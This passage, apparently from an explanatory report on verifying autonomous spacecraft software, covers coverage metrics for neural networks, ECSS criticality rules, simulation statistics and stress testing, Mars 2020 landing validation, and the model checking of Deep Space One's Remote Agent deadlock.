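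A neural network has hardly any conditions of this kind. Its code multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The same few lines run for every input, and often the only decision is whether a sum is positive, so a few tests can reach 100 per cent coverage. Training changes the weights but not the code, so a trained network and one with random weights would get the same coverage score. The complexity limit doesn't help either, because a few nested loops stay well below 15 whether they process a hundred weights or a billion.

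ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes a substitute called neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. Under one version, a test set achieves full coverage if every hidden neuron has a positive value for at least one test. Two tests with exactly opposite inputs can be enough to activate all 100 neurons in a single layer, even though such a layer with three input variables can divide the possible inputs into as many as 166,751 regions, each with its own formula for the output. Low neuron coverage can show that a test set has left part of a network idle, but high coverage is weak evidence that the network makes good decisions.

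Full MC/DC is still useful for the ordinary code around a network, such as the code that reads the sensors, converts units and checks the network's commands. A mistake in that code could make the spacecraft act wrongly even if the network is sound.

### Europe's criticality categories

ECSS standards bind a supplier when the customer writes them into a contract. They sort software into four criticality categories according to the worst result a failure could have and whether something else could compensate for the failure.

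| Worst result of a failure | Without a fallback | With an accepted fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor effects | D | D |

The fallback can be hardware, an operating procedure or other software. Fallback software takes the higher category itself. A neural network that pointed the crew capsule could drop to category B if the capsule had conventional backup control software, but that backup would be category A. Engineers would still have to produce the strictest evidence, but for a program they know how to verify. NASA's five classification factors don't include the presence of a backup.

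The machine learning handbook is guidance and does not cover category A software, so a learned controller whose failure could kill someone is outside its scope unless there is a fallback. ECSS acknowledges that its existing software quality requirements suit deterministic programs and not learned ones. ESA, the European Space Agency, has no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project defines its own.

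### Evidence for learned software

The handbook begins with a network's training and test data, which should represent the conditions in which the network will work, including the difficult ones. Engineers must also keep the two sets apart, because if information leaks from the test set into training, the network can score very well in testing and still perform poorly in service. Another risk is training data that come from a simulator or from a different sensor than the one that will fly.

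Average scores can hide dangerous weaknesses. If 5 per cent of a landing camera's test images are dim, a network could fail on every one of them and still be right 95 per cent of the time. ECSS therefore suggests scoring important subsets separately, such as images taken in low light or images with the most dangerous hazards. Engineers can also add noise, try inputs unlike anything in the training data, and flip bits in the weights to simulate radiation damage. If they compress the network to fit a flight computer, they should evaluate and test it again, because compression can change its outputs.

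The handbook also gives a rare numerical guideline, for the F1 score, which combines the share of a network's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. As a rule of thumb, a score above 0.9 is very good, and engineers should discard a model that scores below 0.8. But ECSS says the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. A network that scores 0.9 on both measures still misses one real case in ten, which might be fine for choosing photographs but not for detecting hazards at a landing site.

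Because complete verification is rarely feasible, ECSS recommends analysing how each part could fail and then containing the network in a "safety cage", a set of rules and backup functions that intervene before a bad output can lead to disaster. The handbook's example is a lunar lander that uses a network's estimate of its distance to the surface to decide when to fire the engines. Firing too early wastes fuel, which the lander may be able to spare, but firing too late would probably cause a crash.

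In this example, a conventional algorithm estimates the distance at the same time as the network. The cage compares the two estimates and checks whether the incoming data resemble the training data. If the estimates differ too much and the data look unfamiliar, the lander can rely on the conventional estimate. ECSS advises against using one learned model to guard another, and suggests that category B networks and their cages share as little hardware as possible. If both of the lander's algorithms use the same faulty lidar, they may agree on the wrong distance, so the handbook also considers a second lidar or a camera.

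GMV's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023), a summary of ESA-funded research, goes further by proposing measures of data and model quality with target values that depend on criticality. GMV, a Spanish technology company, and its partners also propose that developers manage a network's data and trained model alongside the software, with their own milestones and deliverables. This work would continue until the mission ended, since new data might lead to retraining.

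GMV considers simulation and testing sufficient for low-criticality software, provided that the team also tests the whole system. For high-criticality software, it would require formal verification (a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property), and developers would also have to test the network and put it in a safety cage.

The study's own experiments suggest that this proposal would be hard to meet. The researchers found that each tool they tried for verifying individual networks worked only for particular designs, and that the tools were hard to use and did not scale to industrial problems. Taken literally, compulsory proof would keep most large networks out of critical functions until better tools arrive. That may be the right result, but GMV does not present the proposal as a ban. A year later, ECSS was less strict and advised projects to weigh formal methods against a safety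 cage case by case. Nobody had applied GMV's method to a real project when the study ended, so its target values and workload remain untested.

### What developers report

There is little public information about how developers work, partly because many autonomous systems are proprietary. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an anonymous online survey conducted between April and June 2019, so the results predate both NPR 7150.2D and the machine learning handbook.

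The 48 questions covered the respondents' projects, their autonomous components, reuse, standards, verification and bugs. The researchers invited their own contacts, members of relevant mailing lists and more than 300 people who had written papers on autonomy. Of the 129 people who started, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which developers build software from formal models. Among the 99 who named their industry, 40 per cent worked in the space industry. Of the 97 who rated the possible effect of a failure in their application, 45 per cent chose one of the top two categories, catastrophic or hazardous.

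Thirty-eight people described 58 autonomous components in the survey. Rule-based methods accounted for 35 per cent of the components and machine learning for only 12 per cent. The survey divided autonomy into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For each task, between half and two-thirds of the components were fully autonomous.

| Reported practice | Share | Number who answered |
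|---|---|---|
| System went through certification | 24% | 41 |
| Verified performance | 83% | 36 |
| Verified robustness | 61% | 36 |
| Verified safety | 56% | 36 |
| Verified security | 11% | 36 |
| Verified the autonomous functions specifically | 56% | 32 |
| Verified reused software or other material specifically | 19% | 33 |
| Found bugs specific to autonomy | 28% | 32 |

The questions about certification and dangerous applications had different numbers of respondents, and the published results don't show whether the uncertified systems were the dangerous ones. This makes it hard to tell how alarming the certification figure is. Respondents also used "certification" broadly, naming NASA standards, a security configuration guide and their own organisations' internal standards.

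The findings on code reuse are more worrying. Of 30 people who answered, 63 per cent said that at least 30 per cent of the code in their autonomous components was reused. A quarter of the 32 who answered a later question had found bugs caused by reuse. Some of those who did not check reused code separately may have tested it as part of the whole system. Even so, few seem to have followed the principle behind NASA's rule that reused software needs the same verification as new software.

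The researchers tried to reach many kinds of developer, but people chose whether to take part, and many skipped the later questions. Even in a random sample, 24 per cent of 41 answers would be compatible with a true figure of about 14 to 39 per cent. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues expect individual memory errors to cancel out across more than 100 respondents. But averaging would not remove a shared tendency to remember one's own testing as more thorough than it was, and only about a third as many people answered the verification questions.

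No one compared the survey answers with test records either. The results don't include the number of tests, so a developer who reported verifying safety might have run thousands of simulations or watched a single demonstration. They also don't give separate verification figures for space projects. The team is now repeating the survey, which should show whether practice has changed since 2019, when few of these components used machine learning.

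## Simulation: how many runs, which scenarios, and what they can prove

Neither the readiness levels nor the agencies' rules specify how many simulated runs are enough. Statistics can give a number, but only for estimating how often a system fails when conditions vary in a way that engineers have already described. Engineers need other methods to check whether the runs covered the difficult combinations of conditions and whether the simulated spacecraft behaves like the real one.

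### From textbook equations to a checked model

Engineers usually start with equations simple enough for a textbook. For a chaser near a partner in a circular orbit, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations from the docking example are:

x″ = 3ω²x + 2ωy′ + aₓ

y″ = −2ωx′ + aᵧ

z″ = −ω²z + a_z

Here x is the chaser's distance above its partner, y its distance ahead and z its distance to one side. ω is the partner's angular speed around the Earth, a is the acceleration from the chaser's thrusters, and each prime mark means a rate of change. Without thrust, the equations have an exact solution. A chaser that starts 100 metres above its partner, at rest relative to it, ends up about 3.8 kilometres behind after one orbit. If a simulation of these equations gives a different answer, its code has a mistake. Engineers rarely have an exact answer to check a more detailed simulation against.

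Simulations with simple equations also run fast, which matters because reinforcement learning takes thousands to millions of runs. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using them as a quick sanity check and to settle how to measure success. A controller doesn't have to be perfect at this stage, but it should meet some basic criteria before more realistic tests begin.

A detailed simulation adds effects that a simple textbook model leaves out, such as drag, thrusters that fire late, and reaction wheels that reach their top speed. It also includes subsystems affecting each other in ways the designers did not expect. Some teams train a network on the simple model first and then refine it on the detailed one, but how much detail training needs is still an open question.

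Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A model of fuel sloshing in a tank needs a figure for how quickly the sloshing dies down, and if engineers guess it, the added equations may make the results less accurate. Comparing the model with data from a real spacecraft can expose a bad guess, but only for the conditions in the data. A model that matches data from a full tank may be wrong for a nearly empty one.

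### How many runs

A Monte Carlo simulation draws the conditions of each run at random. If the runs are independent and a docking controller has probability p of succeeding in each, its chance of succeeding in all n runs is pⁿ. A controller that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence that a controller succeeds more often than that.

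To show a success probability of at least p with confidence C, engineers choose n so that a controller no better than p would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

pⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

Dividing ln(0.05) by ln(0.99) gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 failure-free runs to show 99 per cent success at 95 per cent confidence. For 99.9 per cent success, it needs 2,995, and each further nine multiplies the number by about ten. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives roughly the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence.

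The 95 per cent describes the test. A controller with a true success rate of 99 per cent would pass the 299-run test about once in 20 attempts. Passing does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular controller is good, because that also depends on how good it was likely to be beforehand.

One failure makes the same claim considerably more expensive. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n runs is:

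pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹

The left-hand term is the chance of no failures, and the right-hand term is the chance of exactly one, which could happen in any of the n runs. Setting the sum to 0.05 and solving for n gives the middle row of this table.

| Failures seen | Runs needed to show 99% success | Runs needed to show 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

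If the failure turns up in a planned batch of 299 and the team stops there, the results support a success rate of only 98.4 per cent. In practice the team will probably fix the fault, but that changes the controller, so the earlier clean runs no longer count in full. Rerunning the same random conditions would add little evidence, because the team has just adjusted the controller to pass them. A team can also mislead itself by drawing new batches until one has no failures, since a controller with a 99 per cent success rate has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 batches. The team can avoid this by setting the batch size and the permitted number of failures in writing before the first run, and by reporting every batch.

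The calculation also depends on what the engineers let vary. Running a trained network through the same approach 299 times provides no more evidence than running it once. A success rate applies to the controller only under the mix of conditions simulated. If every simulated approach took place in good light, 299 successes provide no evidence about approaches in shadow.

### Covering combinations of conditions

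Random draws mostly produce ordinary conditions, so engineers also choose some conditions deliberately. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) lists limits on ten parameters within which the camera system that helped land Perseverance was meant to work. The spacecraft could tilt by up to 45 degrees, turn at up to 50 degrees per second, move sideways at up to 70 metres per second and descend at 60 to 115 metres per second. The other limits covered the Sun's height and direction, the slope, relief and visual texture of the ground, and the error in the spacecraft's initial estimate of its position.

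Testing ten parameters at low, middle and high values in every combination would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs. At a minute per run, that would take 41 days. With five values each, it would take nearly 10 million runs.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs. Testers choose runs so that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with three values each form 45 pairs with nine combinations per pair, or 405 combinations in all. Each run covers 45 of them, and about 15 well-chosen runs can cover them all. Studies of software faults, many by the US standards institute NIST, have found that most failures depend on one or two parameters and very few on more than about six. Testers can therefore cover combinations of three or more parameters if the consequences of failure justify it. In this example, covering every three-way combination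 would take well under 100 runs.

Suppose the vision system misreads the ground only when the Sun is low, the slope is steep and the spacecraft tilts sharply. Those three parameters have 27 combinations of values. A pairwise set of 15 runs covers at most 15 of them and could easily miss the fault. A three-way set would include it, but random sampling would probably miss it. If each condition occurs independently in one run in 100, all three coincide in one run in a million, a risk an engineer might reasonably accept. But real conditions often occur together, as when a gust both tilts a spacecraft and pushes it sideways, so the true figure could be far higher.

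Testers can't calculate a success rate from a combinatorial test set that produced no failures, because they picked the conditions themselves. They can also miss failures that occur between the chosen values, a serious problem for a neural network, which may act very differently in two similar states. And they can only combine the parameters they have thought of. Dutta, of NASA's Langley Research Center, noted that the Mars 2020 camera system was sensitive to dust in the air, so a fuller test set might need an eleventh parameter.

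### Searching for the most likely failure

*V&V Challenges for Modern GNC Systems* (Girouart, Casasco and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of a working group on spacecraft guidance, with members from NASA, European space agencies and research institutes. One theme is that classical Monte Carlo methods cannot identify the conditions that lead to failure. Taken literally, this is too strong, since engineers can replay any run that failed. But if a system fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 3,000 will usually contain no failures. The group suggests using optimisation to steer the runs towards failures. It also found that industry still relies on conventional tools.

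Adaptive stress testing is one way to do this steering. Researchers developed it in the 2010s to test ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. An ordinary simulation draws disturbances at random, such as errors in a sensor reading. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses them, and it learns from each run how to bring about a failure:

1. Engineers define what counts as a failure, such as touching the docking port too fast, and give each possible disturbance a probability.
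2. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives a score equal to the logarithm of its probability. Likely disturbances therefore cost little and unlikely ones cost a lot.
3. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing.
4. The program repeats the process many times, often using reinforcement learning, to find the run with the best total score.

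Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best run is the most likely path to failure that the program has found. Suppose errors in a docking lidar follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a controller crashes either when a single reading is 50 centimetres out or when ten readings in a row are each 10 centimetres too long. Apart from a constant that both cases share, a reading that is z standard deviations out scores −z²/2. The single bad reading scores −12.5 and the ten small errors score −5 in total, which makes the small errors about 1,800 times as likely. A tester who considered only large sensor faults would miss the more likely failure.

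The number of failures found in this way doesn't give a failure rate, because the program picks disturbances that cause crashes. If 400 out of 1,000 runs end in a crash, the search is working well, but many of the 400 may be small variations on one weakness. Engineers also can't put 299 runs without a failure into the formula above, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones.

Weighting each failure can sometimes recover a failure rate. If the program chose a condition in 40 per cent of runs, but it occurs in one real approach in 10,000, each failure under that condition should count as 1/4,000 of a failure. The weighting cannot account for conditions the program never tried, though, and an adaptive search tends to neglect areas that looked safe early. It is simpler to fix the weaknesses and then estimate the rate with fresh random runs.

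The ranking of failures also depends on the probabilities engineers supplied. In the lidar example, the calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. If a warm lidar tends to read long for minutes at a time, ten long readings in a row are far more likely than the score implies.

Hobbs and colleagues' CubeSat team ran both combinatorial and adaptive stress tests on its textbook-level model. Using a simple model is sensible because these methods need many runs, but some of the failures they find may not recur when engineers replay them in a detailed simulation. The tests will also miss any failure caused by something the simple model omits.

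### Model error and credibility

A simulated failure rate can differ from the real one because of sampling error and model error. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of runs, and it shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that number. Model error comes from differences between the simulation and reality, and more runs do not reduce it.

Suppose a lander fails 3 per cent of the time, but its simulation leaves out some effect of the wind and so has a failure rate of 1 per cent. After 300 runs, the team would expect an estimate of about 1 per cent, give or take 1.1 percentage points. After 30,000 runs, the margin would shrink to about 0.1 points, so the team would be much more confident in the wrong answer. The money for another 30,000 runs would be better spent on measuring the wind.

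Even a well-understood planet can have conditions that nobody put in the model. According to Ono and colleagues, Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock core failed because the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder. Repeating trials on firmer rock would not have predicted this failure. Some failed landings have also involved conditions that the simulations left out.

NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The original 2008 version grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. Five of the factors are whether the code solves its equations correctly, whether the results match reality, where the input data came from, how well the team understands the uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to each assumption. The other three are the simulation's record in earlier uses, how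 well the team manages it, and the qualifications of the people who run it.

| Grade | Evidence that results match reality |
|---|---|
| 0 | Too little evidence to grade |
| 1 | The equations agree with simple reference cases |
| 2 | Results agree with experiments, or with other simulations, on simple problems |
| 3 | Results agree with experiments on the problem of interest |
| 4 | Results agree with data from the real system |

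A docking simulation that uses only the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations would get a 1 for validation, whether a team ran it 300 times or 3 million. The 2008 version set the overall grade at the lowest of the eight factor grades, so a team could not make up for poor validation with good management. This makes sense for a safety decision, although it hides whether one factor is weak or all eight are. The individual grades are more useful because they show where to improve the simulation next. Under the standard, each project decides which grades are good enough.

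A new spacecraft's simulation can't reach grade 4 for validation when a team relies on it to decide whether to fly, because data from the real system exist only after it has flown. At best, most teams can test parts of the simulation against experiments and earlier missions.

### The Mars 2020 landing campaign

The landing of Perseverance in February 2021 is a well-documented example, partly because engineers could not rehearse it. Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018) point out in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* that, apart from the landing itself, only simulation could represent the whole sequence.

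*Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team built confidence in that simulation, which consisted of separate models of the atmosphere, the terrain and the spacecraft. The team validated each model by test or analysis and put each one through a certification process. It also drew up a tree of all the events and conditions that a successful landing required. Some of these events and conditions had no matching requirement, so the team planned its checks around both the tree and the requirements. Where gaps remained, it either did more work or took the remaining risk to a review.

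NASA's Mars programme required more than one complete simulation. The POST2 program, from NASA's Langley Research Center, gave the official results, and JPL's DSENDS checked them independently. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes POST2's long record, which includes work on the Pathfinder, Phoenix, Curiosity and InSight landings. A second simulation is good at exposing coding errors, but if both use the same forecast of Martian weather, they will share any mistake in it.

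The forecast took a group of atmospheric scientists and engineers seven years. Mischna, Villar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pre- and Post-entry, Descent and Landing Assessment of the Martian Atmosphere* that they used two models of local weather and treated both as equally reliable, because Mars has too few measurements to show which was more accurate. Together the models gave a wider range of possible conditions than either alone. This was better than choosing one, although the models weren't fully independent, since both took conditions at the edges of their maps from the same global model. The group also simulated landings with winds and air densities from a simulated dust storm, even though storms were very unlikely in that season, and found that the landing system could cope. Outside reviewers checked twice that the range of conditions was wide enough.

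Engineers used these models to simulate the landing thousands of times, according to NASA. JPL (2018) reported that the Monte Carlo runs already included the onboard choice of a safe landing spot, while the team was still building the flight computer that would make that choice.

### Testing the vision system over real ground

Terrain-relative navigation was the main new element of the landing, and also the hardest to simulate convincingly, because its input was a series of photographs. JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes how the system compared these photographs with its map, first matching 15 landmarks across three images to find its rough position, then up to 150 landmarks in each image to refine it. Johnson says the goal was to cut an initial error of 3.2 kilometres to 40 metres within ten seconds.

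A simulated photograph contains only the shadows, textures and camera flaws that somebody programmed into it, so the team also flew the system over real ground. In 2014, a prototype guided a small rocket from a height of 325 metres to a preset landing point (JPL, *NASA Flight Program Tests Mars Lander Vision System*). In 2019, a helicopter carried an engineering model over Death Valley in California, and its crew flew planned manoeuvres while the system collected and analysed images (JPL, *NASA's Mars 2020 Mission Drops in on Death Valley*, 2019). The helicopter climbed 2.6 miles (Fierce Electronics, *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*), or about 4,200 metres, the greatest height at which the system had to start working on Mars.

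According to Johnson, simulations covered the full range of operating conditions and stressed the system beyond usual conditions. Hardware on the ground ran complete landing sequences and helped with debugging. Field flights provided real terrain and light, which the team used to validate its models and settle worries that Johnson calls "worry beads".

Dividing the work between simulation and helicopter flights seems sensible. Simulation can cover ten parameters in combination, which would take more flights than anyone could afford. The flights are needed because generating more simulated images cannot prove that they are realistic. If the system performs over Death Valley as the simulation predicts for that site, engineers have a reason to believe the simulation elsewhere. They still have to trust it for Martian dust and for a fast descent under a parachute, which a helicopter over California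 cannot reproduce.

### Predicted and reconstructed results

After Mars 2020 landed, engineers compared their predictions with the flight. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) covers how far the spacecraft landed from its target. *Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing Instrumentation 2 Trajectory, Aerodynamics, and Atmosphere Reconstruction* (Karlgaard, Schoenenberger and colleagues) reconstructs the descent from pressure sensors on the heat shield, motion sensors and 42 position fixes from the vision system.

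| Quantity | Before landing | After landing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from chosen target | 60 m allowed, 33 m predicted | 8.53 m or better by analysis, 5 m from images |
| Air density at high altitude | Nominal forecast | Up to 150% higher |
| Air density below 40 km | Nominal forecast | Within 12% of the forecast |
| Axial force coefficient, a measure of drag | Pre-flight model | About 2% lower |

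Chen and colleagues had divided the 60 metres among three sources of error: choosing and locating the target, keeping track of position after the last fix, and steering. They conclude that their method bounded the error and that the simulations were accurate. The first conclusion holds for this landing, but the second needs more than one result. Suppose the simulation implied that 99 landings in 100 would come within 33 metres of the target, with errors in each direction following a bell curve. About one landing in ten would then come within 5 metres, so the result fits the prediction, but it would also fit if the simulation had considerably overstated the errors.

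The distance is also measured from a target that the spacecraft chose during its descent. The team had expected it to land in the middle of the landing area, on flat ground, but Johnson told Fierce Electronics that the wind carried it southeast. The system then picked the safest site it could reach with its remaining fuel. It could do this because engineers had loaded a hazard map 20 kilometres on each side in case of such a drift.

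The upper atmosphere was up to two and a half times as dense as forecast, so the spacecraft's entry guidance started early. But the pressure on the heat shield peaked at about 22 kilometres, where the forecast was within 12 per cent. The largest percentage error therefore came where density mattered least. A project that judged its atmosphere model by its average error over all altitudes would have missed this.

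The reconstruction also has errors. NASA required the sensors to be accurate enough to recover the axial force coefficient to within 2 per cent, about the size of the difference that Karlgaard and colleagues found. Tests on spare sensors after launch revealed extra uncertainty, so the sensors could only partly meet their requirements for measuring wind. Wind predictions are therefore among the harder ones to check, even though the wind noticeably moved the landing site.

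Before the landing, Swati Mohan, the mission's guidance operations lead, said in JPL's *Landing NASA's Mars 2020 Rover With Terrain Relative Navigation* that the chance of landing safely at Jezero was 80 to 85 per cent without terrain-relative navigation and 99 per cent with it. IEEE Spectrum quoted her as saying that a figure above 99 per cent came from models and simulations. With 8,000 simulated landings, the sampling error on a 1 per cent failure rate would be only about 0.2 percentage points, so nearly all the doubt about her figure concerned the models' accuracy. The successful landing did little to reduce that doubt, because a spacecraft with an 85 per cent chance would probably have landed safely too. The measurements of density, drag and position are better evidence, because each could have shown a particular model to be wrong.

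## Mathematical proof of software and neural networks

Simulation always leaves some cases untested. Formal methods, which check software by mathematical logic, can cover every case, but only for a simplified description of the software. The two main methods are model checking, in which a computer searches the whole description, and theorem proving, in which people reason about it.

### Model checking and a two-task deadlock

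*A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) describes model checking as deciding whether a model M satisfies a property ψ. The model is a set of states that a program can be in, with the steps that lead from one to another. Engineers usually write ψ in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The checker follows every possible step from the starting state until it either runs out of new states or reports a path that breaks the property.

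The method suits programs in which several tasks share a processor, because the processor can switch between tasks at almost any moment. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but each task is always at one of 11 points, so there are at most 121 pairs of points. A checker that records the states it has visited needs to examine only those pairs, combined with the values of any shared variables, rather than every ordering.

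Suppose two tasks, A and B, take turns. Each keeps a note of how many signals it has received from the other. If the count hasn't changed, the task sleeps until the next signal. When it wakes, it updates its note and signals back. The following can then happen:

1. A compares its note with the counter of B's signals. They match, so A is about to sleep.
2. Before A falls asleep, the processor switches to B.
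3. B signals. The counter goes up, but A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. B finds nothing new from A and goes to sleep.
5. A resumes where it stopped and goes to sleep, waiting for a signal that has already come.

The two tasks are now deadlocked, each waiting forever for the other. Testers could run the program thousands of times without a task switch falling in the short gap between the comparison and the task going to sleep, whereas a model checker tries a switch after every step. The fix is to put both operations in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

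However, each extra yes/no variable can double the number of states, and a 32-bit counter can multiply it by more than four billion. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for example by using a counter that runs 0, 1, 2 and then returns to 0. This counter can still reproduce the deadlock, but a task that missed exactly three signals would see an unchanged count. That can cause a false alarm, so someone has to check any reported path against the real program.

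### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, an engineer states a property and proves that it must hold, usually with a program that checks each logical step. For the two tasks, a useful property is that a sleeping task's note always matches the counter. Only two events could make this false. A task could fall asleep with an outdated note, but the critical section prevents that. The other task could raise the counter by signaling, but the signal also wakes the sleeping task. The property therefore holds after every step, whatever the size of the counter and however long the tasks run. Without the critical section, the proof fails at the gap that causes the deadlock.

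The drawback is that a person must find the right property and do much of the proof by hand. Cardoso and colleagues give examples small or critical enough to justify the work, such as a security-relevant part of PikeOS, an operating system used in spacecraft electronics, and an algorithm for grasping space debris.

### Remote Agent's authority and ground tests

A deadlock of this kind stopped Remote Agent, the program that controlled Deep Space One for part of May 1999. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built it from three parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive broke the schedule into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify faults. One of Remote Agent's goals was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

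According to Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, camera, navigation, pointing and some power switches, but could turn the spacecraft only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. Because managers worried about the effect of temperature changes on the camera, the team simulated a switch failure throughout the run so that the software could not turn the camera off. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent with one command.

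The Remote Agent team ran hundreds of tests on fast, crude simulators and very few on realistic hardware, because it could run only ten tests in four weeks at one facility. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team tested the planner on pairwise combinations of conditions and missed a serious weakness. The planner could run out of time with certain combinations of three durations: the engine's start-up, the wait for the next navigation images and the turn towards the first asteroid.

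By then it was too late to rebuild the test suite, so the team used its knowledge of the planner's model to find 25 moments at which the structure of a plan would change. Replanning might begin at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day run, but the team ran only 88 tests, all at, near or between those moments. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail for about 0.5 per cent of start times. The method was partly a proof by hand, because it relied on an argument that nothing important changed between the chosen moments.

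### What the 1997 analysis found

Two years before the flight, researchers at Ames applied a model checker called SPIN to the core of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they modelled the executive's system of locks in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A task that needed the camera on locked that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background program, the daemon, ran whenever the locks or the recorded state of the spacecraft changed, and interrupted tasks whose locked conditions had failed.

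The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of the original code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. They checked that every task released its locks before it ended, and that every task relying on a broken condition was eventually stopped. In temporal logic, the second requirement is G(broken → F stopped).

SPIN led to the discovery of five errors. Three could violate the stopping requirement, one could let a task end without releasing a lock, and one was a harmless inefficiency. In one of the first three, the daemon checked for new events, found none, and missed an event that arrived before it went to sleep. The executive's programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors. The versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN checked each in at most 20 seconds. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks.

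The researchers used their judgement to simplify the code into a model and did not prove that the model preserved the code's errors. They could check each error SPIN found against the original code, and all five were real. But if SPIN had found nothing, the code could still have contained errors that the model left out.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. It made a plan, replanned around the simulated camera fault, took navigation images and started the ion engine. At about 7 am on Tuesday, controllers noticed that it had not ordered the engine to stop. Its executive was blocked, although the spacecraft was healthy. Controllers collected data through the executive's low-level commands and ended the run. By late afternoon they had traced the problem to a missing critical section, which had left two tasks waiting for each other.

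It was the same mistake that SPIN had found in the daemon, but in code written after the 1997 analysis ended. That analysis was also a trial of the method and lacked the resources to cover the whole executive. Extending it would have taken a lot of work. Searching the new code for the same pattern, a comparison followed by an unprotected wait, would have taken much less and might have been enough.

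JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola of Ames as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If those runs had represented flight conditions, they would have supported a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent per run. The bug then appeared on the first run in space. Although this could have been bad luck, the ground runs probably did not cover the timings that occurred in flight. Havelund and colleagues point out that task timing is sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running.

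That Friday, the flight team gave the Ames researchers the executive's source code and challenged them to find the fault without being told where it was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group received those lines on Saturday afternoon and wrote a simplified version in Java, and by Sunday morning a model checker had found the deadlock. The test was not fully blind, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is therefore better evidence that model checking can quickly confirm a suspected fault than that it can find an unknown one in a large program.

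### The second run and the objectives

Deep Space One's flight team wrote a patch for the deadlock and a new six-hour scenario, and tested both overnight. Managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur, and the team prepared a contingency procedure in case it did. A review board had reasoned similarly since January, rejecting 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten, because each altered a system that had already passed its tests. A model checker could have shown that the patch removed the deadlock, but not that it had no side effects elsewhere.

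On Friday 21 May, Remote Agent ran again with the known bug still in place. It handled three simulated failures: an electronics unit that needed reactivating, a faulty sensor and a thruster stuck closed. It did not fire the ion engine, because a message confirming a preparatory step never reached it. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that the team knew the software was vulnerable to lost messages and had left this out of scope. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, explains that the objectives still counted as met because Remote Agent had started the engine earlier in the week.

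Accounts of how long it ran differ.

| Account | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| JPL's announcement | 29 hours from 11 am on 17 May | Six hours |
| Project report, main text | Confirmed at 11:04 am; fault noticed about 7 am next day | A six-hour scenario |
| Project report, appendix | 5 am on 17 May to 7 pm on 18 May, or 38 hours | 7:15 am to 1:30 pm |

The 29-hour figure runs to about 4 pm on Tuesday, some nine hours after controllers noticed the fault. The 38-hour figure comes from a list of power-on times and probably includes setup and shutdown. Remote Agent therefore operated usefully on its own for at most about 20 hours in the first run, out of a planned two days.

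The team reported meeting 70 per cent of its objectives after the first run and 100 per cent after the second. Nayak and colleagues list 13 objectives, such as replanning after a failure and carrying out plans made on board. Each required the team to demonstrate an ability, but none set a running time or an acceptable failure rate, so the team could meet them all despite a deadlock on the second day.

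Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had focused on the spacecraft models and checked the underlying reasoning programs only as a side effect. They recommended using formal methods on those programs, which stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions could share the cost.

### Neural network controllers and reachable sets

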